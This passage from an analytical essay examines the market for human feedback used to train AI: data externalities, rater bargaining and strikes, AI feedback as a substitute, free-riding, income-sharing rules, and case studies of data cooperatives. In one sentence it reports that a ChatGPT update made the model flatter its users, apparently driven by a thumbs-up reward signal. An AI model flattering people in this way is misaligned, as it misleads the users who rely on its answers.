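In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues model a platform that must pay users enough to offset the privacy they give up. Suppose two users each value their privacy at 1. If their data is unrelated, each must receive 0.50. If the correlation between their data is 0.9, the price falls to 0.22 each, because either user's sale already exposes much of what the other wanted to keep private. The platform then pays 0.44 for both users' data, less than it would pay for one user's data alone. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a user's price never rises as more people share, and that competition between platforms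 does not correct the low prices.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study an intermediary that buys data about consumers' tastes and sells it to a firm, which uses it to set prices. Each consumer's payment depends on how much her data adds to everyone else's. As the number of consumers grows, each payment shrinks towards zero and total payments stay below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. But if the firm learns who each consumer is and can set a personal price for her, her payment stays above zero however many others sell, because their data does not reveal what is peculiar to her.

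Only part of this applies to judgements. In both models, people need compensation for a harm, and the harm from selling shrinks when others have already sold. A doctor who compares two answers needs compensation for four minutes of work, and the work takes just as long however many colleagues have done the same. Other doctors' judgements therefore do not lower the minimum fee she would accept. A price near zero is realistic for a ChatGPT user who clicks on the better of two answers, though low effort explains this better than lost privacy does.

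The developer's side of the bargain does carry over. The better a developer can predict one person's judgement from other people's, the less that judgement is worth to it. The standard reward model strengthens this effect because it averages out whatever is peculiar to one rater. A developer that wanted to tailor a model to a particular person would need that person's own judgements, much as the firm needs the identified consumer's data.

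Externalities also make refusal less effective. If 500 doctors refuse to rate answers but 500 others with similar views agree to do it, the reward model may be much the same as if all 1,000 had taken part. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a mediator remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. This remedy is of little use here, because a developer buys judgements to predict what other people will prefer.

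### The case for bargaining over information

In their 2025 position paper, Vincent and colleagues argue for collective bargaining on broader grounds. Their first premise is that cheap copying drives the price of information towards zero. This does not fit a new comparison of two answers very well, because nobody has a copy to sell and the developer has to pay for somebody's time. The premise is more convincing for a scoring rubric that can grade thousands of answers, or for logs of users' conversations.

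They also argue that information has earned a return mainly because of frictions, such as copyright and the difficulty of extracting useful information from large numbers of documents, and that AI is removing these frictions. One of their examples, developers training on the output of a rival's model, applies directly to feedback. If a cooperative sold its judgements to one company, another could get some of the benefit by training its own model to imitate the first company's answers. Leading developers forbid this in their terms of use, but those terms give the cooperative no claim of its own.

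Vincent and colleagues argue that with the frictions gone, the gains go to whoever has the most capital to act on information everyone can read. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", one or a few actors end up with most of the economic power. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they acknowledge that the link between concentrated capital and higher returns has been an open question and give reasons, but no data, for thinking AI will settle it.

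Some signs suggest that the number of buyers will grow instead. Foody, who runs Mercor, says that companies can adapt an open model to their own needs with a fraction of the resources that frontier development requires. Mercor expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%, as 茄子 reports. It is also planning an Asian office to win customers including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These are a vendor's hopes, and Vincent and colleagues would answer that open models may stay behind the best closed ones and that profiting from them still takes capital. But contributors with more buyers to choose from would depend less on a single powerful organisation.

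Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation could replace collective bargaining, because it responds slowly, applies only within national borders and must contend with AI companies' political influence. Yet their plan relies on regulators to allow such bargaining under competition law. They also admit in a footnote that organised labour could create a "labor cartel" that is unhealthy for markets.

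They expect AI to lower the economic value of many human tasks. They list this as a harm of AI and do not treat it as an objection, but it is the most serious difficulty for collective bargaining. If judging answers is one of those tasks, contributors will become cheaper to replace as AI progress makes bargaining more urgent, so a group would do better to negotiate early.

A collective would also need to know what its data is worth. Vincent and colleagues want researchers to build tools that let producers estimate this, but buyers are already much better able to do so. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data vendors, describes developers testing how much each purchase contributes to a model and blacklisting suppliers of messy data. A developer that does this knows roughly where it is on the curve V(n), which contributors usually don't know.

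### Data strikes

Before there was a market for chatbot feedback, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) tested the effect of withholding data from a film recommender. In *Data Strikes*, they simulated users who deleted their ratings from MovieLens but went on using it. They trained a standard algorithm on the remaining ratings and counted how many of the films each user liked appeared near the top of that user's recommendations. A simulated strike by 30% of users removed 50.2% of the benefit of personalised recommendations in a dataset of one million ratings, and 37.0% in one of 20 million.

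Much of the damage was to the strikers' own recommendations, which became generic because the system no longer had data on their tastes. Users who did not strike lost 25.4% of the benefit in the smaller dataset but only 4.2% in the larger one, where many other people had similar tastes. In the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike before the rest lost as much as they had in the smaller one. The figures for non-strikers are the better guide to feedback, because a rater who stops work does not make the chatbot worse for herself in particular. They suggest that a random 30% of a very large pool of raters would have little leverage.

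Strikes by groups with distinctive tastes were more effective. When half of the women struck, accuracy fell by 0.38% for the other women and 0.09% for everyone else. Strikes by horror fans and by users under 18 also reduced accuracy far more for similar users than for others. These effects are small, but they show that a strike does the most damage when people outside the group can't supply the missing feedback.

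*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes withholding new data from deleting old data. Deletion puts pressure on a company only if it has to retrain or discard its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered one company to delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them, but such orders are rare. *Data Leverage* also covers helping a competitor. Raters could do that by working for another developer, though their old comparisons would be of limited use to the new developer.

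A group can also coordinate what it supplies. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes listeners who promote a song by agreeing where to place it in their playlists. The tactic worked and only marginally affected the recommender's overall performance. It lets a group influence a particular result but gives it little bargaining power, because it hardly hurts the company.

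### What a developer can use instead

AI feedback is the cheapest substitute for human feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose between answers using a short list of written principles, and used its choices in place of human judgements of harmfulness. People still compared answers for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, compared the two sources directly. Human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to a baseline model's summaries 71% of the time, and those from a model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. According to Lambert's textbook, a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. If a developer trusted a model to make the 50,000 medical comparisons, it could replace them for under $500.

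People still have to write the principles that AI judges apply, but a few employees can do that. AI judges also do not match people on every task. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester James Miranda and colleagues found that a well-chosen mixture of human and AI judgements trained better reward models than either source alone. Human judgements helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. A developer that can identify those prompts needs fewer people but has more reason to pay them well.

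When a computer can check the answer, training may not need human preferences. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model (2025) by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems, and its score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company still used reward models for open-ended requests in the version it released for general use.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI, explains why this approach does not extend easily to other professions. Running a program shows whether it works, but no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for such work. 茄子 reports that simulated workplaces where models can practise may replace more human feedback, and that Mercor has bought a company that builds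 them.

Even automatic tests need people to write and check them. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. But once a test works, a developer can run it millions of times without going back to the person who wrote it.

For ordinary judgements in English, developers can also hire abroad. Vendors recruit online in many countries, and Sama's workers in Kenya took home far less than the rates Prolific recommends. A union in one country therefore has to take account of wages in others. In March 2024 Scale AI's labelling platform, Remotasks, shut out workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan with little warning. Projects can also end. 凤凰网 reported that one contractor's work for Mercor stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that the client's project was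 over.

Users' clicks cost a developer almost nothing, and no vendor can supply as many, but they are poor evidence of quality. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, note that search engines learned a great deal from which results people clicked, whereas a conversation gives a much weaker sign of whether the user was satisfied. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model flatter its users. It later said that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Records of people doing a whole task are more valuable. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete work process. App companies hold many of these records and, subject to privacy law,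 can sell them without consulting a users' organisation.

### Where people are hardest to replace

Developers still buy a lot of human work, as Mercor's revenue shows, but the number of preference comparisons a single project needs may have fallen. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (2025) contains just over 40,000, yet reward models trained on it beat the best earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two standard tests. The two companies had different aims, so the comparison is loose. Nvidia also gave its dataset away, so any group offering general-purpose comparisons now competes with a free product.

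Expert knowledge remains expensive. PYMNTS found recruiters offering attorneys rates that suggest developers do not yet trust a model, or a cheaper worker, to do the same job. But developers may need fewer experts as they move to rubrics. For HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 grading criteria. A model then applied the criteria, and its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as the physicians' grades agreed with one another. A developer working this way might need our 500 doctors once, and then only a few of them for updates.

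Doctors who refused to work through one vendor might not hurt the developer much either. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the data breach of March 2026 and had not resumed by July, according to 茄子, so one of the world's largest buyers could do without the best-known vendor for months. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% by 2030. Contractors' pay is its largest cost, so their share of its revenue will probably fall, either because Mercor sells more software or because it pays contractors less for the work it sells.

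AI judges are weaker in less-resourced languages, which have relatively little text and few tools for AI training. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu asked models to judge the same material in 25 languages. The judgements' consistency averaged about 0.3 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), and was especially poor in less-resourced languages. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a developer that doesn't employ speakers of a language cannot easily tell by how much.

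An AI judge can apply a principle about contested values consistently, but this doesn't show that the public accepts the principle. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the respondents' preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. A developer that wants to know how people disagree has to ask them. It doesn't need anyone else's judgement if it chooses a position itself and writes that into its principles.

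Scarce contributors do not necessarily gain much by organising. On the curve used earlier, 50 people whom no one could replace would get 7.1 in total if they bargained separately and 7.7 if they bargained together, because each person's feedback adds nearly as much when the others also contribute as it would alone. A small group of sought-after lawyers is in a similar position. Organising helps most when a group is large and its members could easily replace one another but no outsider could replace them. Speakers of a less-resourced language come closest to this. Even their bargaining power depends on how much the developer wants their feedback. If it is willing to accept mediocre answers in Yoruba, it loses little when Yoruba speakers refuse to help.

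## Free-riding: why people join, stay and share the income

A group that could win better terms may never form, because each person can leave the organising to others. Suppose 1,000 data workers could each get an extra $2 an hour by acting together. Membership costs each of them 50 cents an hour in dues and time, and each person who joins raises the chance of success by 0.001. If they all join, they are certain to win, and each ends up $1.50 an hour better off. But a worker gets the raise if the others win it, whether or not she joined, and her own membership adds only 0.001 × $2, or 0.2 cents an hour, to her expected pay. That is less than the 50 cents she would spend on membership, so if all the workers are self-interested, nobody joins.

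The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of this kind of free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate benefit for taking part. Cooperation is more likely in small groups. If the chance of success depends on the share of the group that joins, each worker in a group of three raises that chance by a third when she joins. This is worth 67 cents to her, so joining pays. In a group of five, joining is worth only 40 cents to her and no longer pays.

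On the numbers above, a worker who joins adds 0.2 cents to the expected hourly pay of each of 999 colleagues, about $2 in total, so she would join if she valued a dollar of theirs at a quarter of a dollar of her own. This does not support Olson's view that even an unselfish person would stay out of a large group, just as she would not fight a flood with a pail. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray also questioned the effect of size, showing in 2001 that a large group can beat a small one if a little effort is almost no burden to each person and further effort gets steadily harder. Clicking on an answer fits that description fairly well, but joining an organisation takes some effort at the outset.

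### Outsiders, undercutters and idle members

A non-member who receives the $2 raise benefits from terms that members paid for. Unions face this problem most directly, because they negotiate for non-members too. A cooperative can keep its surplus for members, but if it persuades a developer to publish its labelling instructions or make a chatbot safer, non-members also benefit.

Undercutting the group does more damage than merely collecting the raise it wins, because it gives the developer an alternative and so weakens everyone who holds out. Suppose the going rate is $20 an hour and the group holds out for $22. An outsider who offers to work for $21 earns more than before, pays no dues and may get all the work she wants. Olson observed that strikes create the same temptation, since pay for those who keep working tends to rise while strikers earn nothing.

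If members share all income equally, some may do very little. In a cooperative of 1,000 members, one who does an extra hour's work worth $20 gets 2 cents of it. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, study a similar problem among organisations, such as hospitals, that want each other's data but cannot pay for it. If everyone receives everything, some collect little and rely on the others' data. They propose that each pair swap records one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. Suppose three hospitals collect 100, 60 and 20 records. Under full sharing, each would have 180. Under the swap rule, they have 180, 140 and 60, and the smallest hospital gets one more record from each of the others for every record it adds.

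Hakim and colleagues prove that this rule has a stable outcome that every participant prefers to any other stable outcome. They also prove that participants have no reason to lie about their costs when an organiser computes that outcome from the costs they report. The rule would suit clinics that exchange comparisons to train their own models. Doctors who sell comparisons to a developer want money and have no use for each other's judgements, so a cooperative would have to tie their pay, or their access to its services, to the work they do.

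### What could persuade people to join

One remedy is a benefit that only members get. Olson describes Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, which gave members unemployment, sickness and retirement pay, and American railway unions that sold accident insurance when many insurers would not cover railway workers. A feedback cooperative might offer a skills test that several buyers accept, or help members challenge a marketplace that has rejected their work. In the example, these benefits would have to be worth at least 49.8 cents an hour to a worker, nearly all that she pays. The cooperative has money left for bargaining only if it can supply the benefits for less, perhaps 30 cents. A company that does no bargaining could then undercut it by selling the same services for 30 cents.

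Olson found few large unions that had survived mainly on benefits such as insurance. Some of the railway unions' insurance schemes lost money, and the unions relied instead on seniority rights, which they had negotiated with employers and which no insurance company could match. A cooperative could similarly give its members first call on the work it has won. American unions have limited scope to favour members in this way because they have a duty to non-members. Cooperatives have no such duty, but in Europe the Data Governance Act's rule on fair access might restrict them.

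Exclusive supply, in which members promise to sell only through the cooperative, stops members from undercutting it, but outsiders still can. It can also cost members far more than they gain. In the medical order, each doctor earned $93 from the surplus for about seven hours' work. If exclusivity made a doctor turn down another 50 hours at $100 an hour from Mercor or Prolific, she would lose $5,000. A promise limited to one client or one order would cost her much less.

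Compulsory membership removes the choice of whether to join. Olson argued that it was the main reason large national unions survived, and in the early 1960s roughly 95% of unionised American workers were under arrangements that made it very hard to stay out. Workers who would never join voluntarily may still vote for compulsion, because each would then pay 50 cents for a certain $2 rather than for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. But compulsion forces people to support an organisation they may disagree with, and its leaders have less reason to serve members who cannot leave. Someone must also set up the organisation before membership can be made compulsory. Since 1947, American law has banned the closed shop, where only union members can be hired. In about half the states, a private employer and a union can still require all staff to pay fees. Self-employed raters have no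 comparable system.

Default membership is a milder version. In the Nordic countries, an organisation that represents enough authors in a field can also license the works of non-members, who are entitled to payment and can usually opt out. A similar scheme could reach millions of chatbot users whom nobody could recruit individually, but it would need new legislation because copyright does not protect a plain comparison. Where the GDPR requires consent, silence is not enough, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not enough either.

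Social pressure can replace compulsion where people know each other. Olson thought a large organisation could use social pressure only if it was a federation of small groups, held together by services such as a central strike fund or a staff of experts. A thousand raters could form 50 groups of 20, perhaps by language or medical specialty, and the good opinion of 19 colleagues may well be worth 50 cents an hour to each rater. But people who rate answers at home under code names have few ties to each other, and the organisation would have to spend money on building them. The groups would also need to bargain together, or they would weaken each other as rival cooperatives do.

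### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that people can often cooperate better than Olson expected. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers, herders and fishers who managed shared canals, pastures and fishing grounds, in some cases for centuries, without private ownership or close government control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let each owner send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter.

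Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. They set clear limits on who could use the resource. Their rules fitted local conditions and linked what people took to what they put in, and users had a say in changing those rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes at low cost. Governments accepted the users' right to organise, and large systems had smaller organisations nested inside bigger ones.

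A file of comparisons does not wear out with use, as an overgrazed pasture does, but members of a feedback cooperative can drive down its price by undercutting it and harm its reputation with buyers by doing poor work. Several of Ostrom's rules would help protect both. The cooperative could admit members by a test, let them vote on rates, and suspend an offender for one order before expelling her. Monitoring would be the expensive part. If a second doctor repeated 5% of the 50,000 medical comparisons, the extra work would cost about $16,700. Unless the budget already allowed for it, that would take more than a third of the cooperative's $47,000 surplus.

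Ostrom also chose cases in which people depended heavily on the resource for their income. Full-time moderators in Nairobi are in a similar position, so they have good reason to attend meetings and watch for cheats. A doctor who rates answers for seven hours a year loses little if the cooperative collapses.

### Letting members set their own terms

Voluntary membership leaves open how many of the terms each member may set for herself. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, model people who choose both whether to join a data pool and how much random noise to add to their data before sharing it. The noise hides the true value, a technique known as differential privacy. Each person holds one number and wants to estimate the average of the population it comes from. Someone who stays out has only her own number, with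 a variance (a measure of the estimate's expected error) of σ². In a pool of k people the variance is

σ²/k + (2/k²) × the sum of 1/ε² over all members

where each member chooses her own ε. A higher ε means less noise, so it improves everyone's estimate but costs her some privacy. The cost is c × k^α × ε, where c is how much she cares about privacy and α describes how the risk changes with the size of the pool. It is negative if a larger crowd hides her better and positive if each new member is one more person who might misuse her data.

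A member who chooses her own ε bears the whole privacy cost of raising it but ignores how much that would improve the others' estimates, so she adds too much noise. In an example from Bassily and colleagues, three people each have σ² and c equal to 1 and α equal to 0. The variance of their pooled estimate is about 1.5 when they choose separately and about 0.9 when an organiser chooses to minimise their total cost. Each would have a variance of 1 alone, so pooling with separate choices is less accurate than not pooling. The problem grows with the size of the pool, because members of a given pool choose an ε that is too low by a factor of the cube root of k, which means ten times too much noise in a pool of 1,000.

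Full decentralisation is therefore highly inefficient unless privacy costs rise steeply with the size of the pool. With α at 0, the ratio of total cost to the lowest achievable cost grows with the cube root of the population, and a large population never forms a stable pool that includes everyone. But if an organiser sets one noise level and people can still choose whether to join, both total cost and accuracy come within a constant factor of the optimum. Almost all of the inefficiency comes from letting members choose their own noise rather than from letting them leave.

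For large populations and α below ½, the bound on total cost, as a multiple of the optimum, is the ratio of the highest c to the lowest, raised to the power of two thirds. If the person who cares most about privacy cares eight times as much as the person who cares least, the total could still be up to four times the optimum. When α is above ½, even the optimum is hardly better than everyone working alone, so coming close to it achieves little. The organiser also has to set a level that people will accept. In another example in the paper, the best common level for five people drives out the one who cares most about privacy.

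Only members benefit from this pool, so the model leaves out the people who worried Olson, those who benefit without joining. Its good result for free entry therefore does not show that people would join a feedback cooperative whose gains reached everyone. Its members also share data to improve their own estimates, whereas raters do it for pay. The case for common terms does carry over. Suppose a developer pays more for comparisons that come with each doctor's specialty and years of experience. If members share the income, a doctor who withholds these details keeps all of the extra privacy but bears only a small part of the group's lost income. The members could vote on one disclosure rule for an order and leave each doctor free to decline the order.

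### Dividing the income

Unequal gains can break up a data pool even when everyone contributes. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025), which tested pooled data for training language models, found that one community gained much more than the others and warned that this might weaken their willingness to collaborate. A cooperative that sells its data can pay more to members who gain less, but its members have to agree on a rule for doing so.

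Suppose A and B each made 100 comparisons and reached the same judgements, which are worth 60 to a developer whether it buys from one or both. C made 50 comparisons on different questions, which add 40, so the pool sells for 100.

| Rule | A | B | C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Per judgement | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Marginal value | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
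| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

Equal shares are simple and suit a group whose members do similar amounts of work, but C, whose judgements are rarer, could earn more by selling alone. Payment per judgement rewards work and is easy to check, but it ignores the value of C's rarer judgements and can encourage people to rush.

A marginal-value rule pays each member what the pool would lose without her. If A and B supply identical judgements, the pool loses nothing by removing either one, so both get zero. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, reject the rule for this reason. The payments can also add up to more than the pool earns. If a cardiologist's and a radiologist's judgements are worth 100 to a developer together but nothing separately, removing either one loses the full 100, so each member is owed 100.

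The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average amount a member adds to the income across every sequence in which the members could have joined. Three members, A, B and C, could have joined in six sequences. A adds 60 in the three where A joins before B and nothing in the other three, so A's average is 30. B's average is also 30, and C's is 40 because C adds 40 in every sequence. The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out all the income, pays interchangeable members equally, pays nothing to a member who never adds anything, and pays each member the same whether the cooperative divides the income from two purchase orders separately or together.

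Paying B strengthens the collective's bargaining position, though C might object because B's judgements add nothing to A's. If B left and sold to the same developer, the developer could get 60 of the value from B and would lose only 40 by refusing A and C. While B is a member, the developer has to deal with the whole group to get anything. Paying members by marginal value would drive out replaceable members like B, who are best placed to undercut the collective. Paying them by Shapley value gives them a reason to stay.

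Under this rule, a member can also earn more by opening a second account. If A submits the same judgements from both accounts, the 60 splits three ways, so A collects 40 and B's share falls to 20. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), one party copied its images of digits up to four times. With each copy, its total payment rose and the honest party's fell. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes a version of the Shapley value that removes the gain from copying, though it may leave part of the income undistributed. A cooperative can guard against duplicate accounts more simply by checking its members' identities.

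Members may also misstate what their time costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that when a market uses sellers' stated costs to decide how much data to take from each, sellers can gain by lying if their pay depends on marginal or Shapley value. To get truthful answers, the market must pay each seller the stated cost plus a premium large enough to remove any gain from lying. A cooperative could avoid asking for costs by posting one rate and letting members accept or decline each order. It would then overpay those who would have worked for less, but the members, as owners, may not mind.

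Calculating Shapley values is a bigger obstacle. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) cites many proposals for dividing revenue this way but says the exact calculation takes too much computation to be practical. It would normally require training a model on every possible combination of members' data. There are seven combinations for three members and about 3 × 10^150 for 500.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a faster way to value each source of data when a language model is trained directly on comparisons. They train a separate model on each source, measure how far each source shifts the model's probability of giving a particular response, and add up the shifts to predict the effect of any combination. Nine sources take nine training runs, instead of one for each of the 511 possible combinations.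 The predictions differed from models trained on the combinations by at most twice as much as repeated training runs on the same data differed from each other.

The nine sources were whole datasets. A model trained on one doctor's 100 comparisons would probably reflect chance more than the doctor's contribution. The values also depended somewhat on which of three reward models Tamine and colleagues used to score the results, so a cooperative would have to choose a reward model before it knew who would gain. The cooperative could reduce both problems by valuing five medical specialties instead of 500 doctors, then paying for each judgement at a rate set in advance for the specialty. Valuing the specialties would take five training runs on the developer's model, or on an open model if the developer refused access.

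## What happened to existing data cooperatives and data trusts

Few data cooperatives have had much income to divide, and most have stayed small. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) compares six of them and identifies four factors that may explain why some last and others close: funding, the environment the cooperative works in, what it offers members, and how much it depends on large companies' platforms and technology. Free-riding falls mainly under what the cooperative offers members. Six cases are too few to show which factor matters most.

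### MIDATA

Researchers from ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences founded MIDATA, the Swiss health data cooperative, in 2015. People open free accounts, store encrypted copies of their health data in them, and decide project by project whether researchers may use the data. An ethics committee elected by the cooperative's members must first approve the researchers' proposal. In one early project, Ally Science, people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms on an app that also logged their location. By July 2018, 8,100 people had registered.

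People came to the data cooperative MIDATA for its app rather than to join the cooperative. According to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*, a person opens an account by taking part in a current project, so the researchers who want the data also recruit the account holders. Joining the cooperative is a separate step, with a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs (about $50), and gives the member one vote at the general assembly. Account holders who don't join have the same rights over their data as members, and members who resign keep their accounts. The fee therefore buys little beyond a vote, and a self-interested account holder would leave the voting to others. This free-riding doesn't shrink the data pool, because researchers can use an account holder's data whether or not she votes.

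MIDATA pays nobody for data and distributes no profits. It compares giving data to donating blood, and argues that payment could attract people who do not have the condition under study or tempt participants to report too often or inaccurately. A feedback cooperative would have to manage these risks, because few doctors would compare answers for hours without pay. MIDATA earns money by providing services to projects on its platform, and the two universities developed the software. It was still operating in 2026, when its *My Data* page announced an award for one of its apps. The same page quotes a May 2026 academic study's statement that MIDATA's model "empowers the people involved the most". The study's title begins "Paradox of data commons", which suggests that its conclusions were more mixed than the quotation.

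### Salus Coop

Javier Creus and Joan Guanyabens founded Salus Coop in Barcelona in 2017. They had realised that medical studies based on hospital records describe only sick people, according to Punt TIC's *do you know saluscoop mobile app*, and they wanted everyone to be able to contribute. *SALUS.COOP* (2016), a study by the consultancy Ideas for Change with support from the Mobile World Capital Barcelona Foundation, had explored how citizens might manage their own health data.

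Salus wrote a licence based on what potential donors said they wanted. It allows only non-profit organisations to use the data, and only for health research. They must share their results openly, anonymise the data as far as possible and stop using it if the donor withdraws consent. Salus reported in slides that no incentive, including money, would change people's willingness to donate. The licence suits these donors, but it excludes the customers with the most money, including commercial AI developers.

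The cooperative's app supported at least one study, in which the research institute ISGlobal asked people about their habits to learn how pollution affects thinking and rest. Datasphere Observatory's *Salus Coop* also describes a project to assemble a group of data donors for COVID-19 research. Lauer, Merkel and colleagues (2024), in *(Data-) Cooperatives in health and social care*, found 36 members on the cooperative's website and no information about its funding. More people may have given data, since app users are not necessarily members.

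Independent evidence about how Salus works is scarce. Tempini and Doughty (2024), in *Still unproven*, interviewed managers at Salus and Liverpool's Civic Data Cooperative, and could find no earlier independent study of how health data cooperatives operate. They found persistent practical problems that managers had neglected because others seemed more urgent, and no specific strategies for solving them. They concluded that the model was still largely unproven more than ten years after the first health data cooperatives appeared. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) lists Creus among its contributors as a co-founder of Salus, but it is unclear whether the cooperative still supplies data to researchers in 2026.

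### Driver's Seat

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for ride-hailing and delivery drivers, came much closer to selling members' data for their benefit. Hays Witt, a labour organiser, and Matt Schumwinger, a data scientist, founded it in 2019. Drivers used a free app that, with their permission, connected to their accounts with companies such as Uber and DoorDash and logged their hours, mileage and pay. The app showed them which company paid best and when. The cooperative also offered the pooled data to cities and transport agencies, which need it for planning but struggle to get it from the companies. DRK Foundation, one of its funders, said drivers would receive dividends once the business made a profit. Users could become members and serve on an elected board.

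Orchi reports in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands* that the cooperative grew from 2,000 users to more than 5,000 between September 2021 and December 2022, and that its app had tracked over five million trips since 2019. Drivers reported earning 13% more on average. For someone making $20 an hour, that would be an extra $2.60 an hour, which is a far better reason to use the app than a possible dividend. But the figure has no comparison group, so it may partly reflect rising pay or drivers' growing experience. Orchi worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative.

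Finding customers seems to have been harder. The app had five thousand users across the 30 or so cities where it was available, an average of fewer than 170 per city. That might be enough to show a driver what others earn, but a transport planner could reasonably doubt that it represents a city's traffic. The cooperative relied on investors and foundations, including the Ford Foundation, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. None of the funders' accounts reports any revenue from selling data, and any dividends they mention are only a prospect.

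By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat's stage of development as "reflection and introspection" and its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry lists ten workers and ten members, so it may count only staff. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) mentions Gridwise and Stride, commercial alternatives that drivers could use to track their own work. It also reports that the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research project at Princeton University, had taken over Driver's Seat.

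The app is still available. According to the Worker's Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*, it will always be free, and drivers who use it can contribute to research on gig work. People who used it under the cooperative have to create new accounts. The description includes no vote or share of profits for drivers, so they seem to have lost their ownership of the service.

The Observatory has a second tool, FairFare, which also collects data from drivers' accounts. Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* explains that researchers built it with a union, Colorado Independent Drivers United, to estimate how much of each fare the companies keep. The union wants the figures for its own campaigns, so the project does not have to find a city to buy them, but it still needs a university to pay for the engineering.

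### Why members join or drift away

In their search, Lauer and colleagues found 26 cooperatives in health and social care, five of which pooled health data. The main challenges they identified included recruiting members and keeping them active. They write that people no longer need to take part once they have shared their information and get the benefits free.

One of the five, polypoly in Berlin, had 333 members in December 2020. Each had paid a €5 fee, and the cooperative had to hold back half of it for legal reasons. That left about €830, probably less than a programmer's weekly wage, toward the cost of building software to store members' data on their own devices. The cooperative planned to earn money later by renting out the data.

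Free-riding is easier to see in Texel Samen Beter, a cooperative that pooled no data. It tried to improve health care on a Dutch island, and islanders could benefit without joining. It started with 109 members, grew to about 700 by 2017 after several recruitment campaigns, and had fallen to about 450 by 2021. It later became an association to save on fees. Free-riding was probably only part of the problem, because the founders took years to agree on clear goals and an energetic president retired.

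Dutch family doctors had a stronger reason to join the cooperatives they set up around 2000 to share evening and weekend work, because the doctors who shared the shifts got more free time. A doctor's average time on call fell from 19 hours a week to four. By 2005 about 95% of family doctors belonged to a cooperative.

Of the 26 in the same review, Savvy, an American patients' cooperative, is the closest to a supplier of human feedback. Its members give companies and researchers their opinions through surveys, interviews and product tests, and receive gift cards, discounts or coupons in return. Savvy can limit free-riding by rewarding only the members who do this work. The review gives no figures for Savvy's membership or sales.

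Cooperative Home Care Associates, a worker-owned firm in New York, raises money from members who have little to invest. It dates from the early 1980s and employed about 2,000 people in 2022. A care worker can buy a $1,000 share by paying $50 up front and then $3.65 a week from her wages for about five years. The firm sells a service with steady demand and also receives public and charitable money. A labelling firm could use the same payment plan, but would find it harder to keep going for five years if its orders lasted only six weeks each.

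### A century of dairy records

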